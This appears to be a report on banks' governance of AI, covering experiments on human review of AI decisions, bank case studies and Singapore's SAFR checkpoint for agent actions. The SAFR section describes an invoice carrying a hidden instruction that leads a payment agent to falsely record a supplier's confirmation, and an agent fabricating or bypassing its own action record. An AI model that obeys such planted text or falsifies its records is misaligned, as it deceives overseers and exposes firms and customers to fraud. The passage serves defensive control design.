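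A test set becomes less informative as developers reuse it. If they adjust the prompt until the chatbot passes 3,000 familiar questions, the pass rate no longer predicts how the chatbot will handle new ones. The validators of CC-014 avoided this problem by testing on accounts from a later period. For a chatbot, they could withhold some questions from the developers and regularly add new ones from real conversations.

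The vendor decides when to withdraw the old version, so the bank may not have time to finish these tests. If the full test takes six weeks and the contract gives 30 days' notice, the bank will have to switch to a partly tested model or turn the chatbot off.

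## Experiments on human review of AI decisions

People who review an AI's decisions can improve them when they know something the AI doesn't and have time to use it. In one lending experiment, giving staff more discretion reduced late payments, but only among borrowers with little public information. Reviewers who had only the AI's information, or a finished draft to approve, did much worse. They followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one, and some missed more than half of the errors researchers had planted. People also don't have time to approve every action of an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

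### What a reviewer needs

A human in the loop, the most common control in ProSight's survey, works only if the reviewer notices a wrong decision and stops it. To do that, reviewers need time to look at the case, information the system lacks, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to block the decision. They also need a reason to disagree, such as a visible contradiction in the AI's explanation or a bonus that depends on how the loans they review turn out.

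A bank's validators should already meet the last three conditions, because effective challenge depends on them, but an employee who spends all day clicking to release refunds may meet none.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it independently. Research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces attributes it to limited attention, and people skip the check most often when they are busy, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Language models may make the problem worse, because their fluent explanations make answers seem more credible.

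*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three older experiments. In 1999, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In 2019, Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. In 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Flight crews and dermatologists are highly trained, so training evidently doesn't remove the bias toward following automated advice.

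Reviewers can also reject AI advice that is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In an experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), experienced auditors discounted high-quality advice from specialists when it relied heavily on AI. A bank therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the AI. If they overrule it in 1 per cent of cases, the AI may be very good, or the reviewers may not be checking its decisions.

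### Lenders who could overrule the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment run in the winter of 2018–19 with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. A neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. A randomly chosen half of the companies got a slider that let them raise or lower the limit to reflect their own expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's figures.

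Over the next two months, late payments fell 13 per cent more among the companies with the slider. These companies moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. The gain came only from customers that were private firms without social media accounts, for which the model had little data. A supplier may know such a customer well from earlier deals. One customer, for example, had promised to pay because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start. For other customers, the slider made no clear difference. Where many lenders competed for the same customer, it made late payment worse, perhaps because suppliers took more risk to win sales.

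The experiment compares more human discretion with less, rather than with none, because the companies already departed from the recommended limits by 62 per cent on average. Suppliers, unlike banks, lend partly to sell their goods. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that provided the model.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and compared the profit on each with the estimated profit had the loan been made on the AI's terms.

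The officers earned 13,153 yuan per loan on average, 9 per cent more than the estimated 12,109 on the AI's terms, but they also granted credit lines that were 27 per cent larger. Their changes reduced the profit on about 43 per cent of loans. They did better when they recorded information the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help repay his father's debt. They did worse with borrowers from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the busiest hours of the day.

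The 9 per cent figure is uncertain because nobody observed what would have happened on the AI's terms. The officers had overruled the AI's rejection for 61 per cent of the loans. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, which understates the benefit of the AI refusing bad loans. The differences between kinds of loan are more convincing, because any error in the assumption affects all kinds similarly.

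In July 2024, the company changed the officers' incentives by including the quality of their loans in their performance reviews. Afterwards, private information added more to profit, and personal ties and approval targets did less damage. But tiredness and distrust of the AI did more damage, so better incentives didn't make up for a lack of time.

Other lending studies support parts of this. *Second Opinions* used data from the American online lender LendingClub, which sent a random subset of borrowers to people for verification. The reviewers generally raised interest rates, and their increases predicted defaults that the AI had missed. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car lending, loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2 per cent higher profits and had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple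 loans but much worse on complex ones, which many banks would instinctively send to a person.

*Rise of the Machines* tested people against a machine, while LendingClub's reviewers worked with one, so the two results don't conflict. Together with Costello and colleagues' experiment, they suggest that a bank should have people review cases with little information on file, where a phone call might reveal something new, rather than cases with a lot of information that is hard to combine.

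Tian Lu of Arizona State University described another field experiment in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Loan evaluators who were shown the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation disagreed with it hardly more often than those who weren't, but they were right more often when they did, because they could spot cases where the factors contradicted each other. The lender rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang described a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

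### A discriminatory model and 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct a biased AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the experiment, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job.

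The applicants were 528 real people who had already done two tasks. In one, which represented work, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, which represented repaying a loan, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return. The professionals picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had picked, and bankers earned €4.40 on average.

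A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much each characteristic had contributed to the applicant's grade.

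The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a bias against them with the generic one. The bias against Italians remained with both models.

The professionals mostly ignored both models, so this was not simple automation bias. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, although the models had been trained on the same applicants, which probably made them look unusually accurate. The models' weak influence was enough to change the direction of the discrimination, while the professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with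 AI as without it.

The professionals lacked the advantages of the suppliers in Costello and colleagues' study. They saw the same six characteristics as the generic model and couldn't phone the applicant, so they had little besides their own preferences to guide them when they departed from the advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback on whether past decisions had been right, and clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

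A bank that relies on loan officers to correct a biased credit model is therefore taking a considerable risk. It would do better to use paired applications to find the bias before launch, and then compare final approval rates, including cases where officers overruled the model.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that extra information also mattered for professional radiologists. Information about the patient's context improved their performance on average, but an AI's predictions didn't.

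### Checking drafts with planted errors

Someone reviewing a draft has to find mistakes without knowing where they are, whereas a reviewer of a credit recommendation can at least compare two applicants. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how well managers in finance and human resources review drafts. An initial survey drew 1,261 of these managers. Each participant in the experiment received five documents with planted errors to check and sign off. Finance managers got budgets and the others got job descriptions. The researchers told participants that the drafts came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee, choosing the label at random.

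Across all managers, labelling the AI an "employee" rather than a "tool" made no significant difference. It did matter among the 23 per cent of those surveyed whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. In that group, managers who believed that an AI employee had written the drafts caught 16 per cent fewer errors than those told it was a tool. This was a fall of 7 percentage points, which implies a drop from about 44 per cent of errors caught to 37 per cent. They also held themselves less responsible for mistakes and asked much more often for a further review, which helps only if the next person reads the draft more carefully.

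The subgroup result is tentative because, even if everyone surveyed had taken part, the group would have had only about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 for each label. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consultancy whose researchers helped run the trial, reports an 18 per cent fall without limiting the figure to this group. For a bank, the low catch rate is more worrying than the effect of the label, because these managers review similar documents in their jobs and still missed more than half of the errors in the better condition.

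Warning people that an AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to help them spot those mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals checked a language model's analyses of marketing data. The researchers explained the code in plain language, repeatedly told them that the AI often made mistakes, and asked them to find some. The professionals still couldn't reliably tell whether an analysis was right. Breaking the analysis into steps and showing alternatives for each step helped, but many struggled to follow the reasoning. A bank shouldn't rely on customer service employees who can't read database queries to approve the queries an agent writes.

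Reviewers may also do worse because they see the AI's answer first. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI they know is usually right, and concludes that helping them is difficult. A bank could ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's, but then it would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

Skill affects whether people respond to a warning about a particular item. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes research based on a survey of 277 accountants who use AI for bookkeeping and on records from 79 firms. Senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff more often accepted its output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain.

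In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three analysts spent a month working on live money-laundering alerts, each with an explanation written by a language model. They said the explanations meaningfully reduced the effort of sorting alerts. This feedback doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong explanation, because reviewers with automation bias would also report less effort.

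### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one:

$$10{,}000 \times 3\ \text{minutes} = 30{,}000\ \text{minutes} = 500\ \text{hours}$$

If each reviewer worked seven hours a day, the bank would need about 71 reviewers. If it gave each case the half hour that the Chinese loan officers had, it would need more than 700.

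Suppose 50 of the 10,000 actions are wrong. An employee reviewing them one after another would see a wrong one about every ten hours. If reviewers caught 44 per cent of errors, like the managers who thought they were checking a tool's work, they would stop 22 wrong actions and let 28 through. The bank would spend about 23 hours of review on each error it stopped. The catch rate would probably be lower, because the managers knew they were taking a test and had errors to find in each set of documents.

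In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua sets out a formal model in which people pay less attention as the AI improves, so a person working with a good AI may do worse than one working with a weaker AI. For example, if an agent makes 500 errors a day and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 100 remain uncorrected. If a new version makes only 200 errors but reviewers pay less attention and catch 40 per cent, 120 remain.

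Reviewing a random 2 per cent of actions takes 10 hours a day, instead of the 500 needed to review them all. The sample of 200 actions contains an average of one of the day's 50 wrong actions, and on about 36 per cent of days it contains none. Reviewers who catch 44 per cent of the wrong actions they see would find none on nearly two days in three. A clean report from such a sample is therefore very weak evidence about that day's actions.

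### Ways to review less

A bank can reduce the workload in several ways. The figures below use the same agent, and assume that errors are spread evenly across its actions:

| Design | Hours a day | Wrong actions a person sees, out of 50 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 500 | 50 | Attention fades |
| Approve only the largest 5% | 25 | 2 or 3 | Smaller errors all go through |
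| Check a random 2% afterwards | 10 | 1 | The action has already happened |
| Add 20 planted errors to that sample | 1 more | No more than before | Measures the reviewers, not the agent |
| Keep one person on the loop day and night | 24 | Depends on the alarms | Single errors look normal |

**Approval above a threshold amount** prevents the most expensive single mistakes, but not a small error that the agent repeats a thousand times. In Lu's experiment, the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, which supports selective review but not choosing cases by amount alone. Costello and colleagues' results suggest also requiring approval when the reviewer can find out something new, such as when one call to the shop would settle whether it has already paid a refund. Firms could also flag cases by the AI's own confidence, though Murray's results with junior accountants show that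 flags can fail with inexperienced staff.

**Random sampling** is much better for measuring errors than for stopping them. Over 20 working days, the 2 per cent sample covers 4,000 actions and contains about 20 errors. If reviewers recognised all of them, the bank could estimate the error rate at 0.5 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. LendingClub's random selection also let researchers compare similar borrowers with and without human review. A bank that picks cases by hand can't easily make this comparison, because those cases were probably riskier to begin with.

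The bank can use planted errors to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. Planting 20 a day would give it 100 results in a five-day week, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. If reviewers catch 44 per cent of planted errors and find 20 real ones, the sample probably contains about 45 real errors. This estimate is reliable only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers would also see about 20 planted errors for every real one, which may keep them more alert than the real work would. Wiles and colleagues used planted errors to measure reviewers once, so their trial is good evidence that the method can expose weak review, but not that regular planting improves review. The bank also has to make sure that nobody can carry out a planted payment.

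**On-the-loop monitoring** suits sudden, widespread failures. An agent that takes 10,000 actions in 24 hours takes about seven a minute, too many for anyone to follow individually, so the monitor has to rely on totals and alarms. If the agent starts paying every refund twice and the monitor takes 20 minutes to notice and stop it, about 140 payments go wrong. Without the monitor, the fault could run until the next morning. The closest parallel among these experiments is the flight crews, who were also supposed to watch an automated system and cross-checked less because it was there. A monitor who has seen no alarms for months may react slowly to the first one.

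These designs work better together. The bank could require approval for the largest payments, check a sample of the rest to measure errors, plant errors to test the people who approve and check payments, and give a monitor the power to stop the agent. That would take about 60 hours a day, roughly an eighth of the time needed to approve every payment. It would still let most small errors through, so the bank would need automatic limits and a way to reverse wrong payments.

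### From experiments to trained bank staff

Many of the participants in these experiments were professionals, which makes the results more relevant to banks than studies of students. But the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made only 12 choices, for a few euros, about people they would never deal with. A real loan officer gets to know a product over years and may eventually hear which borrowers defaulted. A bank can also supply the feedback and guidance that the participants asked for. Its staff might therefore correct a biased model more often than the experiment suggests, if they have information the model lacks.

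For routine approvals, the catch rates in experiments are probably too high. Real reviewers have long queues, have targets to meet and get tired, and a short experiment reproduces none of these conditions. The 24 Chinese officers were experienced and had half an hour for each applicant, but their decisions still got worse at busy times. An employee with three minutes per refund has much less opportunity to find anything the agent missed.

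Experience may also change which mistakes people make. Senior accountants used AI more selectively than juniors, but experienced auditors were too reluctant to accept good advice that relied on AI. A bank that assigned review only to its most senior staff could miss fewer errors but overrule correct decisions more often.

A bank could test its own reviewers by randomly assigning some low-value cases to human review, letting the AI decide the others, and comparing complaints, reversed payments and defaults between the two groups. For a few weeks, it could also plant errors in the cases sent to reviewers and vary how long they have for each one. If reviewers with six minutes catch no more of these errors than those with three, the bank should look for a problem other than time, such as a screen that shows reviewers only what the AI has already seen.

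## How individual firms have adapted their controls

Most banks that have described how they govern AI added it to an existing control process, though not all chose the same one. Commerzbank extended its model risk management, Deka extended its rules for software, and DBS relies heavily on its rules for using data. A group of firms in Singapore has proposed checking each of an AI agent's actions just before it takes effect. The firms describe their committees and procedures in some detail but seldom publish how often their AI is wrong.

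### Three German banks

PwC's *Every Model Matters* contains accounts by staff of Commerzbank, an international commercial bank, Deka, a securities services provider, and KfW, a development bank. All three are subject to the EU's AI Act and to German risk management rules known as MaRisk, which define a model as a quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates. They have still ended up with quite different arrangements:

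| | Commerzbank | Deka | KfW |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in the inventory | The AI system, the model inside it and the use, each classified separately | Models in one inventory, AI systems in another based on the software register | Models in one inventory, AI uses in the register of applications |
| Who decides | The model risk team validates and makes the final classification | Business departments and IT for AI systems, the usual model roles for models | Several departments, with no bank-wide owner for AI uses |
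| Tests before launch | Design, intended use, reliability and relevant risk scenarios | Software tests for AI systems, ordinary validation for models | A checklist and challenge during software development for AI uses, ordinary validation for models |
| After launch | Monitoring, and rules for approving changes | Software rules for AI systems, monitoring and regular validation for models | Monitoring and validation for models, regular comparison of the two inventories |
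| Left unchanged | Three lines of defence, existing risk categories | Model governance, existing risk categories | Three lines of defence, existing risk categories |

At Commerzbank, the team that validates the bank's other models also owns the AI policy and decides how risky each AI system is. The bank's most useful change to its controls is probably the three-part inventory entry. If a chatbot and a drafting assistant run on the same language model, the bank can record one model and two systems, and find both systems when the vendor changes the model. Commerzbank also classifies AI by four kinds of possible damage, which concern human oversight, fairness, transparency and reliability. Including fairness fills a gap in ordinary validation.

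The arrangement has two weak points. The model risk team advises product owners early and later validates high-impact projects, so it may end up reviewing its own advice. The data department, which owns the AI strategy, also maintains the machine-learning guideline that the validators check projects against. The model risk team owns the overall policy, which limits the second problem as long as the team is willing to overrule the guideline.

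Deka keeps AI governance separate from MRM. In their account of Deka's approach, Carsten Wehn and Cäcilia Zirn give three reasons. Staff across IT and the business departments build AI, whereas a few specialists build models. Changing a model can take a long time and may need a supervisor's approval, while AI products change quickly. MaRisk also doesn't cover all of Deka's asset management business. Keeping the two separate lets Deka set up an AI inventory with little effort, by adding two fields to its software register: the system's risk class under the AI Act, and whether Deka is its provider or only its user (the "deployer").

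The drawback is that the AI Act's risk classes measure danger to citizens, not to the bank. The loan chatbot from the earlier examples would fall into a low class, even though wrong answers about fees could be expensive for the bank. Wehn and Zirn therefore recommend a stricter internal rating for systems that could damage the bank's reputation, and using model validators' expertise on critical AI applications. Both recommendations are sensible, but they partly reverse the separation.

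Wehn and Zirn also rely heavily on the AI Act's definition of an AI system as software, but they quote the European Commission's 2021 draft. The final Act refers to a "machine-based system", the definition Hans Elbracht of KfW quotes in the same paper. Their conclusion mostly holds, because the final Act also treats a model as only one component of a system. But a bank that bases its governance on a legal definition should check that the definition is current.

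KfW also has separate guidelines for AI and for models, though each refers to the other. It is less clear who can refuse an AI system. The non-financial risk unit handles compliance with the AI Act and the financial risk unit handles models, but the bank has deliberately not made anyone responsible for AI as a whole. Elbracht argues that centralising too early could hold back a field that is still changing. KfW does have an "AI accelerator", a person whose job is to remove obstacles to AI projects, keep track of all of them and coordinate similar ones, but no one in an equivalent role can stop a project.

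Regularly comparing the two inventories is a simple safeguard that can reveal a credit model someone registered only as an application, but not a tool missing from both. KfW is still discussing how to handle vendors' AI, which British firms named as their most common governance difficulty.

Each bank would probably handle the loan chatbot differently. At Commerzbank, the model risk team would classify it and could validate it. At Deka, it would go through software testing, because it explains fees and produces no quantitative estimate. At KfW, its sponsors would complete the AI checklist and consult the other departments. Of the three, only Commerzbank's ordinary process would clearly send it to people with experience of independent validation.

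None of this shows which arrangement works best. PwC sells advice on AI governance, and the contributors describe their own banks' work. The paper also argues for regulatory change, either dedicated guidance on the AI Act or an exemption for finance from the Act's rules on model governance. None of the three banks reports how many AI systems it has rejected, how many errors its tests found, or how many errors it discovered after launch.

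### DBS and the Singapore toolkit

MAS released an AI risk management toolkit in March 2026 from an industry project called MindForge. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) reports that 24 banks, insurers, investment firms and other partners developed it. The toolkit includes a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies on DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. The case studies average fewer than six pages per firm, and outsiders can't check the unnamed firm's account against other information about it.

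DBS, Singapore's largest bank, starts its controls with how data is used. According to Frontier Enterprise's *DBS’s approach to AI at scale*, the bank reviews every AI use against four principles: the use must be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. Suppose a bank searched customers' card payments for signs of financial trouble. Offering the struggling customers a payment plan might pass the review. Using the same signs to sell them expensive loans would probably fail as surprising and disrespectful, even if it were legal.

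DBS's data office owns this framework and the one for AI governance, and a group-wide committee on responsible data use oversees the work, according to the bank's *Singapore Fintech Festival 2025*. For generative AI, DBS kept the review and added to it. DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* describes a taskforce from several departments that evaluates pilots, and a requirement for more senior managers to clear generative AI uses. Yeo adds that DBS assesses how material each use is and tracks all its AI models in a central repository throughout their lives. DBS released CodeBuddy, an assistant that helps its programmers write code, in phases, with human oversight and strict data controls.

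A review that starts from data can stop a bank from building something it should not build. It doesn't show that the finished system gives correct answers, so DBS also needs the materiality assessments and the monitoring. Its published results are about speed and money. The time AI projects take to produce value fell from 18 months to two or three, and the bank estimates the economic benefit of its AI at about S$1 billion in 2025. Faster projects could mean that DBS has made its reviews more efficient or less thorough, and error rates would help show which.

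The toolkit mostly adapts existing controls. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists its 17 considerations. A model validator would be familiar with those on inventory, testing before deployment, monitoring and change control, but those on guardrails and the ethics of using data go further than most MRM policies.

According to Fintech News Singapore, the operational handbook advises firms to keep using their purchasing and cybersecurity reviews for vendors' AI, and to add checks for whatever those reviews miss. The handbook includes a template, the AI Card, on which a vendor describes a product's intended use, limitations, training data and monitoring. Vendors often refuse to disclose their training data, so firms should decide in advance what they will accept instead, such as a promise to cover certain losses, the firm's own tests or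 a review by an outside auditor.

Which substitute is adequate depends on why the bank wanted the information. A promise to cover its losses may be enough if it wanted the training data because it worried about copyright claims, but if it wanted to know whether the chatbot understands early-repayment fees, it has to run its own tests. Fintech News Singapore also expects most vendors to agree to notify banks of significant changes. That may be optimistic for small banks, given how little influence American banks report having over their vendors.

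### Taking a chatbot from staff to customers

Commonwealth Bank of Australia has described parts of its process for AI that deals with customers. Before launch, an employee independent of the developer must check the system's accuracy, stability and protection of personal data, according to Capital Brief's *CBA considers limiting customer use of external AI*. An authorised employee gives the final approval, and a high-risk project may also have to go to a technical committee. The bank tells customers when they are dealing with AI, except in certain uses such as fraud detection. Its customer chatbot, Ceba, has guardrails that check its answers a second time. This process is close to ordinary validation with a runtime control added. The bank doesn't say how many wrong answers the second check stops.

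Banks in Singapore have published more about guardrails in general. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026) draws on more than 30 uses of generative AI at member banks. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, an accompanying spreadsheet describes each guardrail, where in a system's life it belongs and how a bank might implement it. Banks choose guardrails to suit the characteristics and risk of each use.

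The handbook's two worked examples are summarising documents and writing code. *A Practical Guide to AI Risk Management in Finance*, by the software vendor Unique AI, lists its seven categories of use, which also include translation, content creation and knowledge management. None of the seven is answering customers' questions. A bank could reuse many of the guardrails for a chatbot, but it would have to work out for itself how to hand customers over to staff and handle complaints.

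The loan chatbot can illustrate how these controls might fit together in a staged release. The figures are invented:

| Stage | Who receives the answers | Conversations a day | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call-centre staff, who use them to help customers | 400 | Fewer than 1% wrong in a graded sample |
| 2 | Customers, once an employee has approved each reply | 1,000 | Staff correct fewer than 1% of replies, and few planted errors get past them |
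| 3 | A random 5% of customers, directly | 1,000 | No rise in complaints or repeat calls compared with other customers |
| 4 | All customers | 20,000 | None, but the bank can go back a stage |

**The staff pilot** limits the harm from early mistakes but is a poor measure of accuracy by itself. In 30 days, staff put 12,000 questions to the chatbot and report 120 wrong answers, or 1 per cent. If they notice only 44 per cent of errors, like the managers who checked drafts in the experiment described earlier, the true figure is about 270, or 2.3 per cent. The bank therefore has specialists grade a random sample as well. Staff also use the bank's vocabulary, typing "early settlement charge" where a customer might write "what happens if I just pay it all off". The second stage exposes the chatbot to customers' wording while an employee can still stop a bad reply.

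**Restricted topics** are subjects the chatbot must pass to a person, such as missed payments, bereavement, complaints and whether the bank will accept an applicant. A filter checks each message for them. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 daily conversations are about missed payments. A filter that recognises 95 per cent of them misses 10. If it also wrongly diverts 3 per cent of the other 19,800, staff receive 594 conversations the chatbot could have handled. A stricter filter might miss only two but wrongly divert 1,980. The bank should probably accept many unnecessary hand-overs to protect customers in difficulty.

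The chatbot may answer only from approved documents, and each document needs an owner and an expiry date. If the bank changes a fee on 1 March but leaves the old leaflet in the collection, the chatbot may quote the old fee, and a guardrail that compares the answer with the leaflet would not catch the error.

Output guardrails check the chatbot's answer before the customer sees it. For fees and interest rates, a simple rule that compares every number with the bank's current price list is more reliable than measuring how similar the wording is. If the check fails, the chatbot either sends a standard text the bank has approved or passes the customer to an employee.

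**The hand-over** to an employee should include the conversation so far, so the customer doesn't have to repeat it. If no employee is available, as may happen at 2 a.m., the chatbot should offer to arrange a call instead of trying to answer a restricted question. The bank should track how many customers give up while they wait, because a hand-over meant to be safe may leave them without an answer.

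**Complaint monitoring** starts in earnest at the third stage. If the chatbot makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 1,000, it will make about 28 such mistakes in four weeks while serving 5 per cent of customers, compared with 560 in four weeks after a full launch. The bank picks these customers at random, so it can compare their complaints directly with everyone else's. But complaints arrive late and understate the problem. A customer who was wrongly told that early repayment is free may not find out for a year. If only 2 per cent of misinformed customers complain, three complaints probably means about 150 were misinformed. The bank should then search its records for the same wrong answer and contact every customer who received it.

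Some supervisors help firms with this kind of testing. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) runs a sandbox in which banks develop and test generative AI with its technical guidance and feedback. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) lists the sandbox's three areas as customer experience, risk management and fraud prevention. In Britain, the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme supports firms that are ready to try AI in real markets. Its first cohort, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, and the FCA planned to start a second in April 2026. The December announcement described the firms' aims in general terms but gave no test results.

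### Checking each action before it happens

A staged release helps less with an agent, which may behave well for months and then make an irreversible payment. To address this problem, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms proposed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) in July 2026, which places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will require.

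SAFR fills a gap in the timing of existing controls. According to the summary of the white paper in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), model risk management checks a system before deployment and audit checks it afterwards, but nobody checks it at the moment it acts. When today's systems call in a person, they often just send an email or show an on-screen warning, with no deadline and no record for auditors.

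Suppose a company's payment agent wants to send S$48,000 to a supplier by instant transfer. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the parts of the checkpoint, and the payment would go through them as follows:

1. **The agent declares the action.** It fills in a structured record, the "governance envelope", with what it intends to do, why, and the evidence. Here it records the amount, the supplier's account, the invoice, the matching purchase order and the searches it has made.
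2. **The checkpoint verifies the agent's identity.** It looks the agent up in a register before it considers anything else. An agent that isn't in the register goes no further.
3. **It checks the action against the firm's rules.** This agent may pay approved suppliers up to S$50,000 at a time and S$200,000 a day. It has already paid S$130,000 today, so the new total would be S$178,000, and the payment is within both limits. Other checks are matters of probability, such as whether the evidence is good enough.
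4. **It chooses one of four outcomes.** It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed and flag it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe". The choice depends on whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The supplier's account number changed two days ago and an instant transfer is hard to recall, so the checkpoint escalates.
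5. **A person decides.** The company's treasurer receives the envelope and telephones the supplier on the number already on file. The supplier has not changed its account. The treasurer rejects the payment, and the company has avoided a fraud.
6. **The log records the decision.** It keeps the envelope as the agent submitted it, the limits and rules that applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. Nobody can change an earlier entry without leaving a trace.

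Small differences would change the outcome:

| Payment | Likely outcome under this company's rules |
|---|---|
| S$48,000 to the supplier's usual account | Execute automatically |
| The same payment, but three weeks earlier than usual | Observe |
| S$48,000 to the new account | Escalate |
| S$62,000 to the usual account | Deny, because it exceeds the limit |

Each firm writes its own rules, so another firm might escalate the last payment. The "observe" outcome needs the most care. It suits actions the firm can reverse, but flagging an instant transfer for monitoring only helps the firm notice the loss sooner.

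Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper* compares the checkpoint to the "four-eyes" rule, under which a second person has to approve a transaction, except that software does the approving. The comparison is only partly right, because a good second approver may notice something that no rule covers. The checkpoint caught the changed account only because the company had set it to treat recent changes as unusual. However, the software applies its rules the same way to every payment, no matter how many it checks.

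The envelope is a weakness because the agent fills it in. A fraudster could hide an instruction in the invoice telling the agent to record that the supplier has confirmed the new account. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that a fabricated record can be internally consistent. He proposes comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests to other systems. His employer sells software that makes such records, but the remedy is sound, and Khatchadourian's experiment with deleted log entries supports it.

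Fintech News Singapore describes two ways for firms to connect an agent to SAFR. The agent can produce the record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests the agent sends to other systems. A gateway is harder for a misbehaving agent to bypass and works with agents the firm already has. But it captures the request to pay S$48,000 better than the reasons for it, so the treasurer may have less information with which to judge the request. A bank that can afford both could use each to check the other.

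Escalation also has to stay rare enough for staff to review each payment properly. If the agent makes 4,000 payments a day, the checkpoint escalates 3 per cent of them, and each review takes ten minutes, including a phone call, staff need 20 hours a day. At 15 per cent they need 100 hours, and they will probably drop the phone calls first. The treasurer in the example succeeded by finding information the agent did not have. Human review also worked best in that situation in the lending experiments.

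A bank using SAFR would still have to validate the checkpoint, set limits on its error rate, and retest it after each change to the rules. Some of SAFR's checks may themselves be language models, which can block actions they should allow, as Khatchadourian's gates did. SAFR adds a runtime control to MRM, and a bank could use it with any of the three approaches.

Charltons Quantum expects MAS to start asking firms about SAFR in inspections, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape how MAS supervises firms. This prediction is plausible, but the white paper expressly makes no such commitment.

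### How many agents act alone

SAFR provides for more advanced uses than most of those banks have described. Its case studies involve OCBC and its private bank, Bank of Singapore, along with the non-banks Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle (a digital currency company) and Manulife (an insurer). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes three groups of uses. In payments and treasury, the only group that clearly requires an agent to move money, agents can execute routine transactions within set limits. In wealth management they review documents and write assessments, and in client engagement they draft material for staff.

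Public claims about agents are also hard to interpret. In October, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised Risk.net readers in *An agentic bank?* to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no agreed way to measure the return. Two weeks earlier, Lipsky (2026) reported from an industry conference in *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’* that the models are capable enough, but banks lack the platforms and governance to run agents safely. If so, better models alone won't produce many more autonomous agents.

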